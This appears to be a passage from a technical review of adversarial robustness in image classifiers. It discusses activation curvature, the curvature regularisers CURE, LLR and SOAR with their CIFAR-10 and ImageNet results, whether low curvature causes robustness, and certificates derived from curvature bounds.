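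Training with the penalty was delicate even on smooth networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that performance could collapse without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. They suggest that this may be another reason for the disappointing earlier results.

The ablation provides little evidence about the second failure, because the ReLU network never reached a state where that failure could be tested. A ReLU network could still have a low penalty, good clean accuracy and hidden kinks.

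### Activation curvature in adversarial training

If the activation's second derivative matters so much to a gradient penalty, it might also affect adversarial training, which doesn't need it. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, studied this with the Hessian in input space. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, that Hessian is

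H = Σⱼ aⱼ σ″(wⱼ·x) wⱼwⱼᵀ

where σ is the activation, wⱼ holds the input weights of hidden unit j and aⱼ is its output weight. Each unit bends the output along its own weight vector, in proportion to the activation's second derivative. Singla and colleagues combined this with the bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and argued that a less curved activation should make a network more robust. In adversarially trained networks, they found that activations with higher curvature did have larger top Hessian eigenvalues on a batch of test images.

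They then trained 18-layer residual networks against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD with five restarts. The table lists the smooth activations from most to least curved. LiSHT is x·tanh(x), and Mish is a smooth function similar to SiLU. The early-stopped results come from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Activation | CIFAR-10, training images | CIFAR-10, test images | CIFAR-10, early-stopped | CIFAR-100, test images | CIFAR-100, early-stopped |
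|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% | 18.62% | 22.48% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% | 21.56% | 26.33% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% | 24.27% | 25.88% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 24.29% | 25.82% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 18.81% | 25.91% |

Low curvature greatly reduced overfitting to the attacked training images, which made SiLU 5.5 points more robust than ReLU on CIFAR-100 at the end of training. With early stopping, the two were almost equal on CIFAR-100, and ReLU had the highest robust accuracy of all the activations on CIFAR-10. The theoretical argument assumes that only the curvature changes, but a less curved activation also limits how well the network can fit the attacked images.

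Reducing overfitting did not require a smooth activation. LeakyReLU has a kink at zero, but its slope for negative inputs is k instead of 0, so a larger k gives a smaller bend. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 33.0 to 4.0 points. The size of the bend therefore affects adversarial training, while the gradient penalty also needs a bend that appears in the derivatives computed by backpropagation.

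Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied curvature more systematically. They used three families of activations whose maximum second derivative depends on a single parameter, and trained networks at 8/255 with three published variants of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Below about 15, the three families gave nearly the same results, so the maximum second derivative mattered more than the exact shape of the activation. They trained one network per setting, so the position of the peak is approximate.

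Their explanation uses a different Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. They measured the size of its diagonal entries and found the smallest values in the same range of 4 to 10, which they took as a sign of a flatter loss and better generalisation. These measurements don't directly describe input-space curvature.

The two studies agree more closely than their titles suggest. Singla and colleagues also tested x·sigmoid(βx), a family of activations that Yu and colleagues used. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training rose from 45.24% to 50.63%, while the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 1.8 to 38.6 points. The maximum second derivative of this activation is β/2, so at β = 10 it is 5, which is within the range that Yu and colleagues found best.

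GELU and SiLU, the activations that worked with the gradient penalty, have maximum second derivatives of about 0.8 and 0.5, far below that range. Raising the curvature helps adversarial training but might not help the penalty. As β grows, the second derivative of x·sigmoid(βx) becomes taller and narrower, so the signal about each kink comes from fewer images and becomes noisier. In the limit the function becomes ReLU and the signal disappears. A gradient penalty may therefore work best with an activation of lower maximum curvature than adversarial training does. Training both ways across a range of β would test this.

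## Penalising or bounding curvature directly

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training image but does not constrain the loss further away. In the penalised vision transformer, the loss began to bend a short way along the path to an attacked image. The training methods CURE, LLR and SOAR also penalise that bending. Their results help to answer whether a flat loss makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. Other work bounds the curvature at every input, so that the gradient can be used to prove that no attack within a given radius will succeed.

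### CURE: a penalty on the change in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed curvature regularisation (CURE) to copy the effect of adversarial training on the loss surface. They start from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H, which is small only if the loss has little curvature in every direction. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with standard normal entries, but estimating it well takes many vectors, each requiring another backward pass.

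They save computation by measuring curvature along a single direction, the sign vector of the gradient. Only a few eigenvalues of H are large, and the gradient points roughly towards the eigenvector of the largest. With a difference of gradients in place of Hz, the training loss is

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², where z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this loss to fine-tune a network that has already had standard training. They train for 20 epochs with the Adam optimiser and raise h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The weight λ is 4 for an 18-layer residual network and 8 for a wide residual network.

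The value of h is hard to interpret because z has length one, so how the step compares with the attack radius depends on the pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that pixels run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of 1.5 moves each of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.027 of a level, about 300 times less than an attack at 8/255. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the same step moves each coordinate by the equivalent of 6.9 levels, almost the full attack radius. The larger step fits their stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

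The step size matters when the loss is saturated. For the linear classifier with a margin of 10 that an attacker can reduce by 12, the large step lowers the margin to −0.35 and changes the gradient by 0.59 times the length of the weight vector. The small step lowers the margin only to 9.96 and changes the gradient by 0.000002 times that length. The penalty would therefore have a noticeable effect only with the large step.

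The CIFAR-10 results below are accuracies under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the same figures in the preprint and the conference version. They took the adversarial training figures from Mądry and colleagues and did not retrain those networks.

| Network and test | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
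| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. On SVHN, under ten steps of PGD at 12/255, it reached 28.4% accuracy, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may control higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or that their choices of λ and h may not have been the best ones.

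They also checked for gradient masking. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. The gradient-free attack SPSA left accuracy at 44.5%, so PGD was the stronger attack, as expected when gradients are informative. On 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar margins for all but a few. This rules out severe masking, but SPSA is a weak attack, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss can miss adversarial examples.

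Qin and colleagues re-tested a published CURE network with their multi-targeted attack and measured 37.57% accuracy at 8/255. Part of the drop from 41.4% comes from the network they tested. Its clean accuracy of 80.76% matches neither network in the table, and a 20-step attack already reduced its accuracy to 39.76%. RobustBench lists CURE's wide network at 38.50% under AutoAttack. CURE's robustness is therefore real, but about three points lower than its original evaluation indicated.

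Qin and colleagues then trained CURE themselves, using a better learning-rate schedule and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. CURE's accuracy under the multi-targeted attack rose by 7.9 points to 45.43%. Their adversarially trained network with softplus reached 48.79%, 4.2 points above the published one's 44.54%. They credit most of the improvement to the schedule. Softplus may also have helped CURE in particular, because CURE, like a gradient penalty, differentiates input gradients with respect to the weights, and in a ReLU network those derivatives contain no information about where the kinks are.

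Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's published accuracy with either the released code or their own.

### LLR: a penalty on the largest linearisation error

CURE checks a single step in a fixed direction. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues instead searches the whole ball for the perturbation at which the linear estimate is most wrong. The largest error is the local linearity measure γ, and the training loss is

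ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation that produces γ. Training on a batch of images works as follows:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient at each clean image.
2. Draw a random starting perturbation from the ball.
3. Take a few PGD steps that increase the absolute remainder, and use the final perturbation as δ*.
4. Compute the training loss with this δ* and update the weights.

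LLR's search needs a random start because the remainder and its gradient with respect to δ are both zero at the clean image. Elsewhere, that gradient is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), up to sign. CURE penalises the squared length of this same vector, so LLR's search follows the vector that CURE shrinks.

The last term in LLR's training loss measures the slope only along δ*, whereas the gradient term in the bound on the worst-case loss is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*. LLR's training loss therefore bounds the loss at δ* when λ and μ are at least one, but not necessarily at other perturbations.

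Qin and colleagues argue that the gradient term is almost redundant. They replace the network's scores by their linear approximation at x and expand the loss to second order, which gives the Gauss–Newton matrix G, the first part of the Hessian. If e is the error of this quadratic model at δ, then ½δᵀGδ is at most γ + |e|. For cross-entropy, with p for the probability of the correct class, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (δ·∇ℓ)² ≤ δᵀGδ/p. Combining the two,

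|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + |e|)/p)

So if the quadratic model is accurate and the classifier gives the correct class a reasonable probability, the slope must shrink as γ does. At γ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, with no error, the slope term is at most 0.47. The bound is weak for a saturated network, where the quadratic model is badly wrong and the error e can be as large as the loss.

### LLR's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

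Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks with softplus activations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used 10 or 15 search steps and increased the radius gradually over the first 15 epochs. For comparison, they retrained the other methods with the same architecture and activation, including TRADES, which penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table gives results for the deeper of their two networks.

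| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR and adversarial training are equally accurate under the untargeted attack, but the multi-targeted attack lowers accuracy by 5.5 points for adversarial training and only 2.1 for LLR. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's smaller drop to its flatter loss, on which a weak attack does nearly as well as a strong one. AutoAttack confirmed the result, with RobustBench listing the LLR network at 52.84%, whereas few defences of that period kept their reported accuracy.

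On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR used two search steps per batch. A 152-layer residual network trained this way had 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 69.2%. These figures come from the first 1,000 test images and each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted attack because running it against 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10 that attack reduced accuracy more for adversarial training than for LLR, so leaving it out probably does not favour LLR.

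Training with LLR took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. This fivefold speedup depends on the baseline using 30 attack steps. More recent ImageNet recipes use three, which takes eight network passes per batch. By a similar count, LLR with two steps takes about ten, because its training loss contains an input gradient that must itself be differentiated.

The gradient term was less redundant than the theory suggested. Training with γ alone gave 49.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the multi-targeted attack, and adding the gradient term raised this to 51.13%. On ImageNet, the gradient term raised accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

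At 16/255 on ImageNet, LLR's accuracy under attack was only 6.1%, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%. Two published networks trained against 30-step attacks did little better under attack, at 6.3% and 7.5%, but had clean accuracies of 64.1% and 66.8%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the radius is too large. In one of their examples, the attack erased a kerb beside a bobsled and added faint shapes to the white background, so a person would no longer see the same picture.

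Another possible cause is the training schedule. They report 55 epochs of training and a radius that rises to 16/255 over 90 epochs. If both numbers are right, the radius had reached only about 10/255 when training stopped, but one of them may be a misprint.

### SOAR: a penalty on a second-order upper bound

Ma and colleagues take the Taylor expansion itself as the training objective. Their second-order adversarial regulariser (SOAR) combines the gradient g and the Hessian H into one larger matrix:

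B = [ H  g ; gᵀ  1 ]

With a 1 appended to the perturbation, δ′ = (δ, 1), the quadratic model of the attacker's gain becomes ½δ′ᵀBδ′ − ½. Enclosing the ℓ∞ cube in an ℓ2 ball of radius √d·ε limits the squared length of δ′ to dε² + 1. The gain is then at most

½(dε² + 1)‖B‖F − ½

where ‖B‖F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. Ma and colleagues estimate it by drawing a random vector z and computing the length of Bz, with a difference of gradients in place of the product with H.

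Their formal statement contains a small error. It uses the average length of Bz as the Frobenius norm, but the norm is the square root of the average squared length, and the average length can be up to 20% smaller. Suppose g has length 1.74 and H has one nonzero eigenvalue, 3.02, whose eigenvector is parallel to g and spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates. At 8/255 the true gain on the quadratic model is 7.59, but the printed bound gives 5.96. With the correct norm, the bound is exactly 7.59. The error matters little for training because it amounts to a change in the penalty's weight.

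The bound is also far from tight when the loss is flat. Summing the squared entries of B gives ‖B‖F² = ‖H‖F² + 2‖g‖² + 1. If g and H are both zero, the attacker gains nothing, but the bound is still dε²/2, or 1.51 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That constant has no effect on the weights. For small gradients, the rest of the bound grows with the square of the gradient, so SOAR penalises them much less than the ordinary gradient penalty does.

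Expanding the loss around the clean image produced a saturated network with masked gradients, which transferred attacks broke. Expanding around a random point did no better, with 90.82% accuracy against PGD but 9.16% against transferred images. Ma and colleagues therefore split the radius in half. They move the image up to ε/2 with a random start and one PGD step, then train on the loss at that point plus the penalty for the remaining ε/2.

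They trained a ten-layer residual network, starting from a network with standard training, and capped the penalty at 10. They removed batch normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network, because they could not make SOAR work with it. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FOAR is the first-order penalty after one PGD step, and the last four rows are the components of AutoAttack.

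| Attack | Adversarial training | FOAR | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| Adaptive PGD, ratio loss | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |
| FAB | 39.68% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |

Under attacks on the cross-entropy loss, SOAR appears to be the most robust of the three by more than ten points. Under attacks on the ratio loss, the ranking reverses and SOAR's accuracy is 18.25%, below even that of the first-order penalty. Ma and colleagues report AutoAttack's components separately, so accuracy under the full AutoAttack can only be equal or lower. The gap between the two attacks is larger for ℓ2 perturbations of radius 1.74, where SOAR kept 51.37% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0.97% against the ratio-loss attack.

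### Why SOAR fails under AutoAttack

Ma and colleagues propose three explanations. SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, it may rely partly on gradient masking, or its second-order approximation may be too inaccurate at the full radius.

The evidence for masking is the strongest. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 35.94%, while 1,000 steps of PGD left it at 54.69%. The network also gives its predicted class an average probability of 97.71% on clean test images, almost as high as after standard training. Such high confidence shrinks the cross-entropy gradient but has little effect on attacks that follow score differences. Moving the expansion point by half the radius therefore reduced saturation without eliminating it. Overfitting to cross-entropy attacks is largely the same problem, because a network whose adversarial examples are hard to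 find only with that loss will look robust only to attacks that use it.

An inaccurate approximation should do less harm at smaller radii, and the gap between SOAR and adversarial training does narrow as the radius shrinks. Under the ratio loss, SOAR trails by 20.7 points at 8/255, 16.4 at 6/255 and 7.5 at 4/255, although it leads by 7.3 points on clean images. Saturation would also narrow the gap, so this pattern does not distinguish between the explanations.

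Ma and colleagues point out that gradient masking alone would leave no accuracy against a gradient-free attack, whereas SOAR kept a third of its predictions under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They are right that some of the robustness is genuine, since the same network with standard training scored 0.14% under PGD. But SOAR is less than half as robust as adversarial training, and its impressive PGD results should be set aside.

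### Standing and cost

The next table compares each method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the strongest attack that the same researchers ran. That attack is the most damaging component of AutoAttack for SOAR and the multi-targeted attack for the others.

| Method | Network | Method's accuracy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | Wide ResNet | 37.57% | 44.54% |
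| CURE, retrained with softplus | Wide ResNet-28-8 | 45.43% | 48.79% |
| LLR with softplus | Wide ResNet-28-8 | 51.13% | 48.79% |
| SOAR | ResNet-10 | 18.25% | 38.99% |

Only LLR beat adversarial training, but it scores about the same under AutoAttack as the average CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, and 22 points below the best. The best model is a much larger network adversarially trained on extra synthetic images, so the difference is weak evidence about the value of a curvature penalty. No published result shows what LLR would achieve with the same data and network size.

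The regularisers can also save less computation than their pass counts suggest. CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, against about ten for a strong attack, and CURE fine-tunes for only 20 epochs. SOAR takes three forward and four backward passes per batch, against eleven of each for ten-step adversarial training. But on a wide residual network, an epoch of SOAR took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for adversarial training, because differentiating through input gradients makes each pass slower.

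Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to lower curvature through the learning rate instead of an explicit penalty. Training with a large learning rate tends to settle where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. They prove that a larger learning rate also gives a smaller expected top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, under conditions that include a smooth loss, training close to convergence, and a layer-by-layer ratio of activation size to sensitivity that doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

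Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a residual network and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but made training about four times slower, while a larger learning rate added almost no computation. They measured the stability of attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction, and did not set out to measure robust accuracy. Greater stability does not guarantee higher robust accuracy, because an attribution map can be stable even when the decision boundary is close to the image.

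The one-step method SORA also avoids a penalty, because it uses its curvature estimate only to set the size of the attack's step.

### Whether low curvature causes robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim that adversarial training works because it lowers curvature. Their argument has four premises of unequal strength.

Several independent measurements support the premise that adversarial training lowers curvature, as long as the training attack takes enough steps. This evidence is correlational, so a common cause could also explain it.

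By their Theorem 1 on the quadratic model, lower curvature moves the nearest adversarial example further away if the gradient and the loss gap stay fixed. But training changes both. For example, multiplying a linear classifier's weights by 0.1 leaves every prediction and every distance to the boundary the same. Yet for an image with a margin of 1 that an attacker can reduce by 1.2, it cuts the second-order term of the loss from 0.142 to 0.0018. The gradient and the loss gap also shrink, which cancels the effect of the lower curvature. Low curvature of the loss is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the classifier's confidence is taken into account.

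**CURE lowers curvature without adversarial training.** CURE and adversarial fine-tuning produce very similar profiles of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and curvature fell while robust accuracy rose throughout CURE's fine-tuning. But CURE is not wholly separate from training on attacked images. It uses the gradient at x + hz, which is an FGSM image at 6.9/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, though it never minimises the loss there.

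LLR is closer still to adversarial training. Suppose that the loss at δ* is above its linear estimate and that the estimate itself predicts a rise of s = δ*·∇ℓ(x). On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 3, γ a weight of 3 and the gradient term a weight of 6. Substituting the definition of γ turns the training loss into

3ℓ(x) + 3(ℓ(x + δ*) − ℓ(x) − s) + 6s = 3ℓ(x + δ*) + 3s

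The clean loss cancels, leaving the loss on a perturbed image plus a penalty on the slope. The CIFAR-10 weights of 2, 4 and 3 give 4ℓ(x + δ*) − 2ℓ(x) − s. LLR's success thus shows that linearity is a good criterion for choosing training perturbations, but it cannot show that flatness works without such perturbations. SOAR also trains on the loss at an attacked image.

**The gain comes from curvature, not from another effect of the penalty.** This premise is the weakest, because none of these penalties acts on curvature alone. The slopes of the scores set both the gradient and the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, so an optimiser can reduce CURE's penalty by making the scores less steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report gradient norms for the CURE networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from smaller gradients. Conversely, the gradient-penalised transformer had nearly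 the same curvature at the clean images as the adversarially trained one, although its penalty contained no curvature term. It was still 4.5 points less robust.

CURE's shortfall counts against the claim that lower curvature explains the whole effect of adversarial training. It does not refute the weaker causal claim, because CURE controls curvature in one direction at one distance, and a loss can be flat along the gradient sign and still rise steeply elsewhere in the ball.

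The best controlled evidence comes from a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment in which Qin and colleagues trained networks with one or two search steps, using either adversarial training or LLR without its gradient term.

| Training | Clean | Multi-targeted attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 1 step | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2 steps | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR without gradient term, 1 step | 93.03% | 1.60% |
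| LLR without gradient term, 2 steps | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With two steps, the methods differed only in the quantity the search maximised and in how the training loss used the result. Penalising the linearisation error raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.5%. The penalty probably removes the training benefit of curving the loss so that a short search misses its high values, which lets later short searches keep finding them. One step was not enough, which suggests that the penalty works only when the search finds the places where the loss bends.

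A mathematical version of the causal claim holds. The worst-case loss is at most twice the sum of the clean loss and γ, so if both are small enough, the network must be robust, however it was trained. In practice, a search can underestimate γ, so a trained network may only appear to meet this condition.

### Certificates from a curvature bound

A bound on the curvature at every input removes the need for a search. Let F be the difference between the correct class's score and the score of one wrong class, and suppose that F never curves downwards faster than K: uᵀ∇²F(x)u ≥ −K for every input x and every u of length one. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can then lower F by at most ‖∇F‖r + ½Kr², so F stays positive as long as

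r < (√(‖∇F‖² + 2KF) − ‖∇F‖)/K

The smallest of these radii over all wrong classes is a certificate, meaning that no attack within that distance can change the prediction. The formula resembles the lower bound in Theorem 1 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but it doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic. It also turns Finlay and Oberman's condition into a proof, because ½Kε² is guaranteed to bound the remainder ω(ε), which they could only estimate from samples.

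Suppose F = 2, ‖∇F‖ = 1 and K = 2. The certified radius is then (√9 − 1)/2 = 1. A certificate based on the gradient alone would need the steepest slope anywhere, since the gradient could grow between x and the boundary. If that slope is 4, the certified radius is only 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes the model's confidence but not the certified radius, because F, its gradient and K all scale by the same amount.

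The benchmark radii are hard to certify. For the same image, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 requires K to be at most 12. Covering the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so K must be at most 0.17.

The main problem is finding a valid K. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's contribution to the Hessian of F is its output weight a times the activation's second derivative times wwᵀ, where w holds the unit's input weights. The second derivative of softplus is between 0 and ¼, so the downward curvature of F is at most a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of Σ|a|wwᵀ, summed over the units with negative a. This bound depends only on the weights and holds for every input. A ReLU network has no such bound, because its slope jumps at each kink.

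The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all these units reach their maximum curvature at the same input, and it becomes more pessimistic with depth. If g has slope at most L and curvature at most K, and a further layer has slope at most L′ and curvature at most K′, the combined curvature is at most L′K + K′L². With a slope of 2 and a curvature of 1 in every layer, the bound is 1 for one layer, 6 for two, 28 for three and 120 for four. If every layer instead has a slope of at most 1, the bound grows only from 1 to 4. Curvature certificates therefore work best in networks whose layers also have small slopes.

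Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi (2020) developed this approach in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They look for the boundary point closest to x by minimising half the squared distance from x plus a multiple of F. Neither the boundary nor F is convex in general, but if the multiple is small enough relative to the curvature bound, the upward curvature of the distance term outweighs any downward curvature of F and the sum is convex. Gradient descent can then find the global minimum, which gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. The certificate is the best limit over all such multiples, and it equals the exact distance if the corresponding minimum lies on the boundary.

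They also used the bound as a penalty during training. On MNIST, the share of test images both correctly classified and certified was 69.79% for networks with two layers, 57.78% with three and 53.19% with four. Networks trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, reached about 45% at each depth. The lead over these networks shrank from about 25 points to 9 with depth, as expected if the curvature bound loosens with each layer.

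*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) extended the idea by computing curvature bounds layer by layer and using them as a penalty on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. CURE and LLR measure curvature only at points reached by a gradient step or a short search, so they scale to large networks but cannot certify robustness for any image.
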